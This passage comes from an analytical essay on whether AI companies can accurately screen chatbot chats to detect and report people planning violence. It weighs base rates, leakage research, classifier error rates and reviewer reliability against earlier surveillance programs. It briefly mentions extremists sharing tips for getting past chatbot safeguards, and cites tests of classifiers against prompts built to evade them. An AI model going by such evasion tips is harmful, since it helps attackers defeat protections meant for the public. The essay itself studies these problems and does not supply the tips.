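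In 2015 Congress replaced bulk collection with a system in which the NSA obtained court orders for phone records up to two steps from a suspect number. According to the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board's 2020 report, the agency still received 151 million records in 2016, 534 million in 2017 and 434 million in 2018, some of them duplicates. The board noted that the 2018 records came from only 14 court orders and covered more than 19 million phone numbers, which is about 1.4 million per order.

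These records produced very little. Setzer (2020), in *Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board Releases Report on NSA Call Detail*, reports that from 2015 to 2019, two of the 15 intelligence reports that cited the records gave the FBI information it did not have from elsewhere. One led the FBI to vet a person and take no further action, and the other concerned a phone number the authorities already knew. The whole program produced one significant investigation. According to PCLOB, the NSA suspended it in early 2019 after weighing its intelligence value against its costs and problems with the data.

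Starting from a suspect therefore does not guarantee success. The government could already request a suspect's records from phone companies in other ways, and the program's results did not justify collecting millions of additional records.

### Matching air passengers against names and patterns

Germany's passenger screening combines both methods. Airlines send booking data to a unit at the Federal Criminal Police Office, where software compares it with police databases and with patterns meant to reveal suspicious travel. Staff check every match before passing it on. The latest official figures are in the Deutscher Bundestag's *Verarbeitung von Fluggastdaten in Deutschland im Jahr 2025* (2026), the government's answer to questions from members of parliament.

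| Germany, 2025 | Number |
|---|---|
| Passenger records processed | 627,904,616 |
| Passengers (frequent flyers count more than once) | 176,893,553 |
| Cases from database matches | 242,427 |
| Cases from pattern matches | 4,615 |
| Cases that staff confirmed and passed on | 100,406 |
| Wanted people whom officers met and identified | 12,819 |

The software mostly searched for people and objects already on a police list, and database matches produced 98% of the cases. Staff still confirmed only about 41% of all cases and dropped the rest. Some errors probably arose because different people share a name. A search for unknown individuals is unlikely to produce fewer false matches than this search for known ones.

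The suspect-led part of the system finds people. Of the 12,819 wanted passengers, 1,556 had an arrest notice, 2,848 were people whose whereabouts the authorities wanted to know, and 5,408 were to be stopped and checked openly. Officers were to observe or covertly check another 2,549 and refuse entry to 458. A further 76,204 reports concerned wanted objects, and the government has not evaluated their results. The unit also answered 4,580 requests for past travel data in individual cases.

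The pattern search produced about one case per 38,000 passengers, but the government did not publish how many of these cases staff confirmed or how they ended, so its precision could be anywhere from 0% to 100%. The government also did not count how many of the people found by either method had any connection to terrorism. An arrest notice can concern fraud or drugs instead.

The system has grown quickly, but these gaps remain. Passenger numbers were 125.7 million in 2023, according to Heise's *BKA*, and rose by 41% over the next two years. The police unit has 100 staff, so each would have to check about 11 cases every working day to get through the 2025 cases. This workload is feasible only because the software produces one case for roughly every 700 passengers.

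### The National Research Council's verdict

In 2008 a committee of the National Research Council concluded that identifying terrorists automatically, through data mining or any other known method, was "neither feasible as an objective nor desirable as a goal." Its technical argument, similar to Jonas and Harper's, was that without a clear idea of what a threatening pattern looks like, software can only search for anomalies, which would produce more false leads than investigators had time to check.

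The committee also stressed the shortage of ground truth, meaning cases where somebody knows the right answer. A bank learns from its customers which fraud alerts were correct and can improve its software accordingly. Counterterrorism agencies seldom learn whether their alerts were correct, because terrorists are rare and nobody knows which people in a database are terrorists. Terrorists also try to disguise what they do.

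National Research Council members thought some pattern searches could be useful, such as searches for activities that had preceded earlier attacks or for steps that an attack on a particular target would require. Such searches might uncover similar plots, and might force terrorists to give up proven methods for untried ones. But the members thought a match should only suggest where to investigate, and that officials should never arrest people, search them or deny them rights because of a match alone.

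The committee was especially wary of software that infers intent. Capability leaves fairly concrete evidence, such as training or the purchase of suspicious items, but analysts have to infer intent from things like whom people talk to and what they read or search for online. The committee thought that suspecting people because of their associations and intellectual explorations was a step toward "thought crime". It did not want to forbid the practice in all circumstances but called for special precautions.

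It had also found little evidence that anyone had effectively evaluated the automated programs then in use. Part of its verdict was therefore a prediction based on the nature of the problem, not a finding that each program had been tried and failed.

### What defenders say about the record

Defenders of these programs argue that the public hears about failures but not successes, because revealing how an agency found a plot would help the next plotter avoid detection. This is a reasonable explanation for the silence about the successors to Total Information Awareness, but it is less convincing for the lack of known successes from the phone records program. The oversight board saw classified material and gave the intelligence agencies its draft account of the program's effectiveness to check for factual errors. The agencies had strong reason to mention any secret success, but the board found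 none that met its test.

Two of the board's five members dissented from parts of the report. One of them, Elisebeth Collins Cook, thought the program needed changes but should continue, and she disputed the analysis of its effectiveness, Rappler reported. Counting foiled plots is arguably too narrow a test. In the days after an attack abroad, learning that the attackers had no contacts in the United States lets investigators concentrate on other leads. The board accepted that this was useful but questioned whether it justified collecting the whole country's phone records.

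Defenders have better evidence from programs that collect the content of communications. In July 2014 the same board reviewed a program under which the NSA collects the calls and emails of chosen foreigners abroad, and judged it much more favorably. Unlike with the phone records, the agency chose its targets individually and could read the content. The comparison can't separate the effects of these two differences, but it fits the view that a search works better when it begins with a suspect and when investigators can see what the suspect said.

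Deterrence is harder to assess. Some people may have abandoned a plot because they expected someone to notice, and no evaluation would count them. But anyone could claim this about any program, so it doesn't help tell good programs from useless ones. The National Research Council wanted governments to apply a stricter test than "it's better than doing nothing."

### How far the record applies to chatbots

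The failed searches all relied on weak signs of danger, not on what people said they were going to do. The German police used age, sex, religion and education, the airport officers used facial expressions and body language, and the NSA used the numbers and times in phone records. The disappointing results are good evidence against relying on such signs, but only indirect evidence about screening text in which a user may describe a planned attack.

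Software can recognize an explicit threat, so looking for one is more like the searches for known patterns, which the committee thought could produce leads, than like a search for anomalies. The German court similarly contrasted the search for inconspicuous sleepers with earlier searches for people whose specific behavior set them apart. A user who writes out a plan has done something specific, but the company still has to screen everyone else's chats to find that plan.

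Language models can use context that these older methods lacked. A man who describes waiting for a woman in a parking lot may be drafting a screenplay or planning a murder, and the rest of the conversation often shows which. A profile based on age and religion would give the same result in both cases. Using the context could lower the false positive rate a great deal, but it can't reveal facts the user left out.

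Chats may also add more to an investigation than the phone records did. The FBI already had other ways to get a suspect's call history, whereas a chatbot company may hold the only written evidence of a plan. Once the company makes a referral, the police have a named person and can switch to a suspect-led investigation. Chat screening would then help people decide where to look, which is the purpose the committee had in mind for pattern searches.

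Other difficulties apply to chat logs almost unchanged. Attackers are still rare, however well software analyzes a message, and a company that refers a user often never learns whether the user intended violence. Its software can therefore become very good at predicting which chats alarm its reviewers without getting better at predicting violence.

Forcing terrorists to change their methods is also less useful in chatbot monitoring. A group that can no longer buy a certain chemical may have to use an untested bomb, which can fail, but a lone attacker who stops confiding in a chatbot loses nothing he needs for the attack, unless the chatbot was helping him prepare.

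The same qualities that make chats better evidence also make screening them more intrusive. The German court regarded the profile data as typically less personal than telephone calls, and said an intrusion is particularly serious when it breaks an expectation of confidentiality. Many people tell a chatbot things they would not say on the phone. Greater accuracy might justify greater intrusion, but a company or government that makes this argument has to show that its screening is more accurate.

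### What would show that chats are different

The National Academy of Sciences published the committee's framework for judging such programs. Under this framework, a program needs outside testers, because no agency or vendor should do all the testing of a program it is promoting. Where possible, neither the testers nor the people they test should know which cases are real. Operators should document failures as well as successes, show that the false positive rate is acceptable given what happens to the people identified, and quickly repair the harm from mistakes.

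The committee thought that, at a minimum, a program should be able to find known terrorists hidden in a large set of other people's records. A first test of chat screening could be similar, since police hold the chat logs of some attackers. An independent tester could take 30 of these logs, cut each one off before the attack, and mix them with 100,000 harmless logs chosen because they look dangerous. The company's software and reviewers would then decide which users to refer.

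Suppose they picked out 27 of the 30 attackers and 50 of the harmless users. The same error rates in the earlier example, with 1,000 planners and a million harmless users who resemble them, would produce 900 correct referrals and 500 wrong ones, a precision of 64%. If they picked out 5,000 of the harmless users instead, the example would produce 50,000 wrong referrals and precision would be under 2%. Such a test would easily tell these two systems apart.

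A test on past attackers' chat logs would measure sensitivity only roughly. If it found 27 of 30 attackers, the true sensitivity could plausibly be anywhere from 73% to 98%. The result would apply only to attackers who resemble earlier ones and who used a chatbot. The logs would have to be unpublished, because a language model may have been trained on text about a famous case and recognize it. Jesse Van Rootselaar's chats will be unsuitable once the court releases them.

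A second test would be to check whether referrals told the police something new and whether that changed the outcome, as the oversight board did for phone records. Reviewers with access to both company and police files could do this for the 200-odd referrals OpenAI made in a single quarter. They would also record how many of the people referred were harmless and how the referral affected them. If 40 referrals had led the police to a weapon and a plan that nobody else had reported, chat screening would have achieved far more than the German profile search did. If the police already knew about most of the people referred, or found nothing beyond the messages, the referrals would look more like the phone records.

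## How many attackers reveal their plans to a chatbot

Screening can find an attacker only if that person uses a chatbot and types something that reveals the plan. Its results therefore depend on how many users are planning violence and how many of them reveal it. The earlier examples assumed 1,000 planners per billion users. Counts of real attacks can support a number 60 times smaller or 50 times larger, depending on the definition of an attack.

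### How the definition changes the base rate

One narrow category is the mass public shooting, in which the attacker kills at least four people in a public place. *Communication of Intent to Do Harm Preceding Mass Public Shootings* (Peterson, Erickson and colleagues, 2021) draws on a database that contains 101 such attackers in the United States from 1999 to 2019, or about five a year. The FBI's category of active shootings has no minimum number of deaths and covers shootings in public places where police or bystanders could still affect the outcome. The FBI recorded 30 in 2017, the most in any year up to then, according to *A Study of the Pre-Attack Behaviors of Active Shooters* (Silver, Simons and Craun, 2018). In the European Union, the police agency Europol counted 45 terrorist attacks in 2025, about half of which failed or were foiled, according to *EU warns of a chilling new terror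 menace 25 years after 9/11* (Cook, 2026).

Dividing each count by the population at the time gives a rough base rate. The last row uses the FBI's estimate of about 17,000 murders in the United States in 2024.

| What the count covers | Number per year | Per billion people |
|---|---|---|
| Mass public shooters, US, 1999–2019 | 4.8 | 16 |
| Active shootings, US, 2017 | 30 | 90 |
| Terrorist attacks, including failed and foiled ones, EU, 2025 | 45 | 100 |
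| Arrests for suspected terrorist links, EU, 2025 | 486 | 1,100 |
| Murders, US, 2024 | 17,000 | 50,000 |

Some rows count attackers and others count incidents or suspects, so only their rough size matters. The counts may be too high because some of the 486 suspects were probably not preparing an attack, and many murderers plan nothing. They may also be too low because they all leave out people who prepared an attack and gave up before anyone noticed. Threats against a named person would form an even larger category.

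The definition of attack planning used so far covers any serious violence against other people, so the bottom rows of the table fit it better than the top rows. The Florida analyst who told ChatGPT that he would kill his former girlfriend meets that definition, but a count of mass attacks wouldn't have included him even if he had killed her.

Europol keeps no statistics on what it calls nihilistic violent extremism, meaning violence for its own sake or for status in an online group, because definitions differ and some of the acts count as ordinary crime. Cook describes a 16-year-old in Finland who stabbed three fellow students in 2025 and allegedly shared a manifesto in WhatsApp groups. He gave no political motive, so a count of terrorist attacks could easily leave out his attack, even though chat screening is supposed to find people like him.

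### How often attackers tell somebody

Nobody has measured how many attackers reveal their plans to a chatbot. The closest evidence is research on leakage, most of which predates chatbots. Peterson and colleagues summarize several earlier studies, shown here with their own result and the FBI's.

| Attackers studied | Number of cases | Share with leakage |
|---|---|---|
| The 15 deadliest shootings, 1998–2018 | 15 | 87% |
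| School shootings (US Secret Service) | 37 | 81% (someone else knew in advance) |
| Adult mass murderers | 30 | 67% |
| Adolescent mass murderers | 34 | 58% (made threatening statements) |
| Public mass shooters, 1990–2014 | 115 | 58% |
| Active shooters, 2000–2013 (FBI) | 63 | 56% |
| Mass public shooters, 1966–2019 | 170 | 46.5% |

The highest figures come from small samples of notorious attacks or school shootings. Investigators and reporters look harder at a famous case, so they are more likely to find an old remark. The 46.5% may be too low because Peterson and colleagues relied on public records, which are thin for obscure cases. The FBI had police files, but they were detailed enough to use for only 63 of its 160 shootings. Those 63 had more deaths on average and were more likely to have happened in schools or places of worship.

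Young attackers leak much more often than adults. In the FBI study, seven of the eight attackers under 18 leaked, compared with 51% of the adults. Peterson and colleagues found that 12 of the 13 people who attacked schools below college level leaked.

These percentages overstate how much leakage a chat-screening system could use, because the term is broad. The FBI counted boasts and innuendo, and one of its examples is a man who talked to a gas station clerk about killing "a family." In the larger database, only 35 of the 170 attackers (21%) said specifically that they would carry out a shooting. Most of those who leaked did so in person, often to a coworker, a wife or a girlfriend, and only ten of the 170 (6%) leaked online.

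Chatbots could raise that last figure, because someone who wants help may well tell a chatbot what they would never post publicly. Peterson and colleagues conclude that leakage is more often a cry for help than a bid for fame. Attackers who had been in counseling leaked 73% of the time, compared with about 36% of the others, and those who had been suicidal before the attack also leaked more often. Attackers driven by psychosis were less likely to leak, with only a third doing so.

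Other attackers keep quiet on purpose. *The Tree of Life Synagogue Attack* examines Robert Bowers, who murdered 11 people in Pittsburgh in 2018. He posted often on the social network Gab, but revealed his plan there only about a minute before the attack. He had posted less and less over the preceding week, and nothing the day before. Software that looked for rising activity would have ranked him as less worrying as the attack approached.

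A post that late is useless for prevention, and some researchers account for this in their definitions. *Leaking in Intimate Partner Homicide*, a review of research on people who killed their partners, distinguishes leakage from "leaking," a wider term that also covers threats, preparations and an interest in earlier crimes. Behavior counts as leaking only if other people could observe it in time to intervene. A chatbot user who kept asking about past massacres would meet this definition if the company could see the chats. The wider definition includes more attackers, but also history students and true-crime fans.

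One finding from the FBI study supports screening. Thirty-five attackers leaked their intent, and no bystander reported the leakage to the police. Bystanders reported other worrying behavior in 41% of the cases, but when they heard about violent intent, they may have feared overreacting or not known what the police would do. A company that reported such remarks could therefore give the police information that friends and relatives usually keep to themselves. There is often enough time to act, too, because 77% of the shooters whose planning the FBI could date had planned for a week or longer.

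### How many people say the same things and never attack

A likelihood ratio compares the share of attackers who leak their plans with the share of harmless people who make similar remarks, and leakage studies rarely measure the second share. Silver and colleagues compared the shooters they studied with the general population only on mental health and suicidal behavior, and they warn readers not to treat the other behaviors as predictors of violence.

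Suicidal thoughts are common among active shooters, but very few people who have them become shooters. The FBI found that 21 of the 63 shooters (33%) had suicidal thoughts or attempted suicide within a year of the attack. In a 2015 national survey, 4% of American adults had seriously thought about suicide in the past year. The likelihood ratio is about 8, although the true figure could be higher because the files often had no information on the subject. If one person in 11 million becomes an active shooter in a given year, as in 2017, the chance for someone who is suicidal is about one in 1.3 million.

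Leakage would be stronger evidence, but how much stronger depends on how common it is in the general population, which is unknown. If 1% of people each year say something that the FBI would have counted as leakage had they later attacked, the likelihood ratio is 56, and about one in 190,000 of those people will become an active shooter that year. If only 0.1% of people say such things, the figure is about one in 19,000.

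Silver and colleagues state, citing six earlier works, that direct threats are not correlated with later targeted violence. In their own sample, 65% of the shooters had not threatened a target, and of the 22 who had made a threat or confronted a target, only three did so in writing or electronically. An attacker who warns the target can expect more police and locked doors, but the target never sees a private chat, so an attacker has less reason to keep quiet there. The research on threats is therefore a poor guide to how often attackers confide in a chatbot, though it is better evidence that many people who threaten violence don't intend it.

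### What attackers have asked chatbots

*“Tell me how to make a bomb”* (2026), by ICCT, a counterterrorism research center in The Hague, is the most systematic count of recent cases. It identified at least 11 terrorist and extremist plots in Europe and North America that involved generative AI between the start of 2025 and late October 2026, or about six a year. Europol counted 45 attacks in the EU alone in 2025. If both counts were complete, chatbots would have played a part in a small minority of plots, but ICCT could count only cases where the AI use became public.

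In several cases, the attacker asked a chatbot about explosives. Las Vegas police said that the soldier who blew up a Tesla Cybertruck outside a hotel on January 1, 2025, had asked ChatGPT about explosives. Federal prosecutors said that the man who bombed a fertility clinic in Palm Springs, California, that May had researched explosives with an AI chat program. *AI models provide assistance to terror attacks* (McElroy, 2026) reports a finding by Tech Against Terrorism that a cell aligned with Al Qaeda used ChatGPT to research bomb-making before a deadly explosion in New Delhi in November 2025.

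Software can easily pick out questions about explosives from recipes and homework, but it would have more trouble telling an attacker's questions from those of chemistry students, thriller writers and people who have just read about a bombing. OpenAI notes that people ask about violence for factual, historical, educational and preventive reasons. Little is publicly known about whether software flagged any of these three users before the attack, and a flag based on the subject alone would have been weak evidence of intent.

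The shooting at Florida State University in April 2025, which killed two people and injured five, would have been harder to catch. According to The Next Web, Florida opened a criminal investigation into OpenAI over allegations that ChatGPT had advised the gunman, including telling him how to operate a firearm moments before he opened fire. Many new gun owners ask how their weapon works. Even if software had flagged that exchange at once, a human reviewer would have had no time to read it, so only earlier conversations could have given a useful warning.

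Massachusetts prosecutors say that a teenager accused of a double murder in August 2026 had asked ChatGPT for "theoretical ideas or fantasy stories" about killing his family (CNN, *Teen charged with murder of mother and brother used ChatGPT*, 2026). If they are right, his request would have resembled those of many teenagers who write horror. The mention of his own family might have distinguished it, but a user can leave that out. ICCT notes that extremists also share tips for getting past chatbots' safeguards, so a fictional label may be a disguise.

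Too little is public about other cases to judge them. Police in Montreal allege that a teenager they arrested in August 2026 used AI while planning a school attack, but have not described the conversations. The Next Web also mentions a lawsuit that accuses OpenAI of ignoring three warnings about a dangerous user, including its own flag for a possible mass-casualty attack.

Users such as the Florida analyst and the woman who threatened a sheriff's office stated their intent most clearly, and neither carried out an attack. Most of the attackers described here reportedly asked questions that could have had an innocent explanation. The main exception is the Tumbler Ridge killer, whose chats alarmed some of OpenAI's staff. The difference between the two groups may arise partly because the police stopped the people who stated a plan openly, but it would also appear if many people who announce violence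 don't mean it.

### Why the known cases mislead

Most of the cases of completed attacks seem to have become known when investigators looked into the attacker's chatbot use afterward and reinterpreted the old conversations. In Tumbler Ridge, OpenAI had flagged the account months before the attack, but this became public only after the killings. Nobody outside the companies has looked in the same way at people who asked similar questions but didn't attack anyone.

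If one in a million of ChatGPT's 2.5 billion daily messages asked for a story about murdering a family, there would be 2,500 such requests a day, or more than 900,000 a year. The real rate could be ten times higher or lower, but either way, such a request would do little to identify an attacker in advance, even if it looked damning in court later.

More attackers will also use chatbots simply because more people do. If half of all adults use one, about half of attackers will too, even if chatbot use has no connection with violence. A rising number of cases is therefore weak evidence that dangerous people are especially likely to confide in chatbots.

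Known cases can also understate how often attackers use chatbots. Some attackers delete their conversations or run a model on their own computer, and police may not look for chats when a case is already clear. Foiled plots, however, overstate how often plotters reveal their plans. Police usually hear about a plot because someone noticed it, so a study of averted attacks will find leakage in nearly all of them and miss plotters who told no one and gave up.

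A better study would start with every attack in a given year, such as Europol's 45, instead of the cases where AI turned up. For each attacker, investigators would record whether they had used a chatbot, what they had revealed to it, and how long before the attack they did so. The results would give the missing sensitivity figure. To find the false positive rate, a company would have to count how many users in a random sample had written something equally alarming.

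### Low, middle and high estimates

Until someone does that study, any estimate must rest on assumptions. The three estimates below assume a billion users, with planners as common among them as attackers are in the US and EU figures. That rate may be slightly too low, since about a third of the people arrested in the EU were under 18 and chatbots are popular with young people.

The low estimate includes only people who carry out a mass or terrorist attack, or come close enough to appear in official counts, which is about 100 per billion people. It assumes that 6% of them would reveal the plan to a chatbot, the same as the share of mass shooters who leaked their plans online.

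The middle estimate adds people who seriously prepare such an attack and then give up or are never noticed. It assumes ten planners for every one in the official counts, which gives 1,000. This multiplier is a guess, because nobody counts abandoned plots. The number of terrorism arrests in the EU is similar to that total, but it supports the estimate only loosely, since many suspects may have planned nothing. The estimate also assumes that 21% of planners reveal the plan, which is the proportion of mass shooters who told anyone specifically about a shooting.

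The high estimate includes anyone preparing to kill another person. It starts from 50,000 murders per billion people and assumes that one in five was planned, which gives 10,000. For each planned murder, it adds four people who prepared a killing but did not carry it out, bringing the total to 50,000. It then assumes that 56% of them say something detectable, which is the FBI's figure for leakage of any kind. Applying that figure to chatbots generously assumes that people would tell a chatbot as readily as a friend. The figure also comes from active shooters, who may differ from people planning to kill a partner.

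| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planners per billion users | 100 | 1,000 | 50,000 |
| Base rate | 1 in 10 million | 1 in 1 million | 1 in 20,000 |
| Share who reveal the plan | 6% | 21% | 56% |
| Detectable planners | 6 | 210 | 28,000 |

The number of planners varies by a factor of 500, but the number a company could detect varies by a factor of more than 4,500, because the wider definitions are paired with the assumption that people reveal more. If software found every detectable planner and flagged only 10,000 harmless users, its precision would be 0.06% on the low estimate, 2% on the middle one and 74% on the high one.

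OpenAI would make about 800 referrals a year at the quarterly rate that Rijo reported, which allows a rough check on how many could be right. On the low estimate, at most six of those referrals could concern someone about to carry out a mass attack, even if OpenAI found everyone who revealed a plan. On the middle estimate, at most 210 could concern someone preparing one. On the high estimate, nearly all of the referrals could be right, but OpenAI would be referring no more than 3% of the planners it could detect.

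The public referrals include alleged threats against a former girlfriend and a son, which suggests that the high estimate's definition is the most relevant to OpenAI's work. A referral about a planned murder at home can be correct without preventing a mass shooting. If OpenAI reported how many of its referrals concerned mass attacks and how many concerned threats against a particular person, outsiders could compare each group with the right base rate.

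## How accurate automated flags, human reviewers and police referrals are

Someone who tells a chatbot they are planning an attack can still escape notice if the software doesn't flag the conversation or a reviewer dismisses the flag. AI companies have published almost nothing that measures how often this happens, or how many of their reports to the police are right. Some evidence comes from tests of similar software, studies of professionals who try to predict violence and, to a lesser extent, the outcomes of a few reported cases.

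### What the published tests measure

Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has published the sensitivity or the false positive rate of the software that flags violent users. Their system cards, the technical documents they release with new models, mostly report how the model replies, such as how often it helps with a violent request or refuses a harmless one. Good scores on these measures don't show that the monitoring works, because ChatGPT could refuse to help plan a stabbing while the separate screening software failed to flag the person who asked.

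Researchers have measured error rates on real conversations for a related problem, stopping Claude from helping people make chemical and biological weapons. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) tested classifiers built for this purpose on 10,000 computer-generated prompts designed to get around Claude's safeguards. The classifiers reduced the share of prompts that worked from 86% to 4.4%, but they also made Claude refuse an extra 0.38% of ordinary traffic. A later version, described in *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), had a refusal rate of 0.05% on real traffic.

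If software for detecting threats wrongly flagged 0.05% of conversations, a harmless user who had 100 conversations in a year would have up to a 5% chance of being wrongly flagged at least once. A real threat detector might have a lower error rate, because a company can set a higher cutoff for sending a case to reviewers than for refusing a request. It might also have a higher one, because people make threats in everyday language, while questions about making such weapons contain technical terms that few other people use.

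### Why balanced tests overstate precision

Researchers often test classifiers on roughly equal numbers of harmful and harmless examples, since a realistic sample of chats would contain hardly any threats. On a balanced set, the odds that an example is harmful are 1 to 1 before the software flags anything, so the odds after a flag equal the likelihood ratio. If p is the precision on the balanced set and b is the base rate in real use, then:

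odds after a flag in real use = b/(1 − b) × p/(1 − p)

In the table below, the base rate is the share of conversations that contain a real threat. This share is probably smaller than the share of users planning an attack, because those users also have many harmless conversations.

| Precision on a balanced test | Likelihood ratio | Precision if 1 in 100 is a threat | If 1 in 10,000 is | If 1 in a million is |
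|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 9 | 8% | 0.09% | 0.0009% |
| 99% | 99 | 50% | 1% | 0.01% |
| 99.9% | 999 | 91% | 9% | 0.1% |

A classifier that seems nearly perfect in a paper could therefore be wrong in 99 of every 100 flags it raises in use. The F1 score, a common measure that combines precision and sensitivity, also depends on how common threats are in the data. Software with 95% sensitivity and a 5% false positive rate has an F1 score of 95% when half the conversations are threats. If one conversation in 10,000 were a threat, the score would be about 0.4%.

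Test sets are also too small to establish the very low error rates that screening needs. If software flags none of 1,000 harmless examples, its actual false positive rate could plausibly be as high as 0.3%, or 3,000 false flags per million harmless conversations.

### Harmless people who write like attackers

Most false flags probably come from the small group of harmless users who write things that resemble attack planning. Suppose one harmless user in 1,000 belongs to this group, and the software wrongly flags 5% of the group but only one in a million of everyone else. Among a million harmless users, it would flag about 50 from the group and one from the rest. Making the software better at recognizing ordinary conversations, such as those about recipes and homework, would then prevent only about one of the 51 false flags.

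Fiction is one source of such mistakes. A thriller needs a victim, a weapon and a plan, so a draft can contain all the details listed in OpenAI's older criteria. The user is more likely to be writing a novel if they ask about pacing or dialogue, and less likely if they name their own boss. But novelists also draw on real people, and anyone can label a real plan as fiction.

Role-play is harder to judge because the chatbot writes part of the story. It may introduce a gun and prompt the user to say what the character does next. The user's answer then looks like an unprompted threat to anyone who reads it without the chatbot's messages. The Brazilian farmer's lawyer complained that investigators received only the farmer's own messages, and this complaint matters for the same reason, whether or not the farmer was role-playing.

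Angry people usually name a real target, because they are angry with someone. Their messages the following week often reveal more than the outburst does, since someone who was venting may have moved on, while someone planning an attack may come back with practical questions. A reviewer who decides within an hour won't have seen those later messages, but waiting a week for them may mean acting too late.

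Intrusive thoughts can produce especially misleading text. Some people, often those with obsessive-compulsive disorder, have unwanted thoughts of harming someone they love. A new mother might describe exactly how she could stab her baby and ask how to make sure she never does. Her message includes a victim, a weapon and an opportunity, and the main sign that she is harmless is her horror at the idea. Clinicians generally don't regard such thoughts as a sign of danger in someone who is horrified by them, but a classifier that gives too little weight to the horror will classify the message as a plan to kill.

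Journalists and historians may spend months asking how killers chose their targets, and they paste in manifestos full of other people's threats. Interview notes and deadlines elsewhere in their accounts will often show that they are doing research. OpenAI has stopped trying to tell such users from dangerous ones when they ask about past mass attacks. Under rules it announced in October 2026, ChatGPT gives everyone less detail about these attacks, "regardless of a user's age or reason for asking," as Constantin reported. This avoids a difficult classification but gives historians worse answers. A company can't avoid that classification when it decides whom to report to the police.

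### OpenAI's results on context

More context should help with most of these cases, and OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) gives some evidence of progress. OpenAI trained ChatGPT to detect when earlier parts of a conversation change the meaning of a later request. It also introduced safety summaries, short notes about worrying things a user wrote in earlier conversations. A specially trained model writes the notes, and OpenAI keeps them for a limited time and uses them only when there is a serious safety concern.

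OpenAI then tested how often ChatGPT gave the intended safe reply in difficult conversations designed to resemble high-risk situations.

| Improvement in safe replies | Harm to others | Suicide and self-harm |
|---|---|---|
| Within one long conversation | 16% | 50% |
| Across several conversations (GPT-5.5 Instant) | 52% | 39% |

OpenAI did not give the scores before and after, or say whether the percentages are relative gains or percentage points. No score can exceed 100%, so if the 52% gain is relative, ChatGPT previously gave the intended reply in at most 66% of the tests. If it is in percentage points, the figure was at most 48%. Either way, ChatGPT had been failing at least a third of these tests, in which the signs of danger to others were spread over several conversations.

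These tests measure replies, and a false alarm does much less harm in a reply than in a referral. If ChatGPT wrongly suspects a crime writer, the writer gets a cautious answer, perhaps missing some details. OpenAI found that users had no meaningful preference between replies with and without the summaries in everyday chats, but those include few of the hard cases. OpenAI published no false positive rate for flags or referrals, so the results can't show whether fewer harmless people are now at risk of a police visit.

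The summaries could also introduce mistakes. In more than 4,000 evaluations, they scored an average of 4.93 out of 5 for safety relevance but 4.34 for factuality. If the lowest possible score was 1, that factuality average is consistent with serious failures in up to about 16% of summaries, although the real share is probably much smaller. A summary that left out "I'm terrified that I might" would make an intrusive thought look like a threat. OpenAI didn't say whether its human reviewers see these summaries. If they do, they could repeat the software's errors while believing they had checked its output.

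### How well professionals predict violence

Human review can correct the software only if people are better at judging who is dangerous. *The Accuracy of Predictions of Violence to Others* (Lidz, Mulvey and Gardner, 1993) compared 357 patients whom clinicians at a psychiatric emergency department thought might become violent with 357 similar patients who had raised no such concern. Over the next six months, 53% of the first group and 36% of the second committed some violence.

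Within this sample, the clinicians had a sensitivity of about 60% and a false positive rate of about 42%, which gives a likelihood ratio of only 1.4. Their predictions about women were no better than chance. More than half of the patients who worried them did become violent, but mainly because violence was common throughout the sample. If only 1% of patients had become violent, clinicians with the same sensitivity and false positive rate would have been right about 1.4% of the patients who worried them.

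Threat assessment teams in schools have done better. Cornell, Maeng and colleagues (2018), in *Student Threat Assessment as a Standard School Safety Practice*, analyzed 1,865 cases from 785 schools in Virginia. The odds that a student would try to carry out a threat were about 12 times higher when the school's team had classified it as serious. This odds ratio means that the likelihood ratio of a "serious" rating was at most about 12. The teams may be more accurate than this suggests, because they act on threats they rate as serious and so prevent some attempts. They also had an advantage over a chatbot company, since school staff can talk to the student, the parents and the teachers.

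Both results are well below the likelihood ratio of 40 assumed for the specialist in the earlier example of sequential review, where three-quarters of referrals were right. The company's precision would fall to about 46% with a ratio of 12, and to about 9% with the clinicians' ratio of 1.4.

The comparison with clinicians casts less doubt on the ratio of 80 that the example assumed for the first reviewer. Much of what the software flags may be obviously harmless, such as a question about a video game, and a person can dismiss it without predicting what the user will do. Later stages require prediction, because most of the harmless users who remain are furious or write convincing fiction. A written plan may also be stronger evidence than what the clinicians had, but nobody has published a test of how much stronger.

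### Whether reviewers agree

Two reviewers who often disagree about the same cases can't both be accurate. In October 2025, OpenAI reported that mental health clinicians agreed 71% to 77% of the time when judging ChatGPT's replies in sensitive conversations. The clinicians were rating replies, not deciding whom to report, but the result suggests that experts often reach different conclusions about the same text.

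Because referrals are rare, two reviewers could agree on almost all cases and still often disagree about which ones to refer. Suppose each escalates 100 of 10,000 cases and they agree on 99% of the 10,000. They disagree on 100 cases, so each has dismissed 50 of the 100 cases the other escalated. Whether the company escalates a user would then depend heavily on which reviewer read the chat. If the two had picked their 100 cases at random, they would still have agreed about 98% of the time.

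High agreement among reviewers doesn't guarantee accuracy. Reviewers who all follow the rule "escalate anyone who mentions a gun" will agree almost perfectly, but they will escalate many hunters who pose no threat. A company should therefore measure agreement and accuracy separately.

OpenAI's staff and leaders may have disagreed over the Tumbler Ridge account because they differed on how much risk justifies a call to the police, not on how dangerous the user was. A company could distinguish between these disagreements by asking reviewers to write down the probability of violence before recommending any action. If two reviewers both put the risk at 5% and only one would call the police, a clearer threshold would help. If one wrote 1% and the other 50%, they would need better evidence or training.

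### A small team with a long queue

In 2025, OpenAI described the people who review conversations about planned harm to others as "a small team trained on our usage policies." This training prepares them to recognize violations of the rules, which is easier than judging whether a user will hurt someone. OpenAI consults mental health and behavioral experts only about hard cases, and the team must recognize which cases are hard.

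Pulitzer Center describes the team as trawling through millions of messages. There is no public figure for the team's size, the number of cases waiting or how long they wait. These figures matter because a long queue can make even a good reviewer too late to help. Suppose the software flags 1,100 cases a day and the staff can read 1,000. After 70 days, 7,000 cases are waiting and a new one takes a week to reach a reader. Of the active shooters whose planning the FBI could date in its study, 23% had planned for less than a week. Reviewers working through that queue in order would probably reach many such people too late, even if the software had flagged them immediately.

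A company can read the most alarming cases first. According to the arrest report in the Florida sheriff's office case, as described in *Claude Can't Report You, but Someone at Anthropic Can*, Anthropic's reviewers read the woman's messages because they were so severe. Sorting by severity works for open threats but works badly for someone like the Florida State University gunman, whose question about operating a firearm would have ranked near the bottom.

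A backlog also encourages staff to review doubtful cases less carefully. They can dismiss these cases too quickly, which misses more planners, or pass them on too readily, which sends more harmless people to the next stage. Only data on how decisions change as the queue grows would show which happens.

### The 200 referrals

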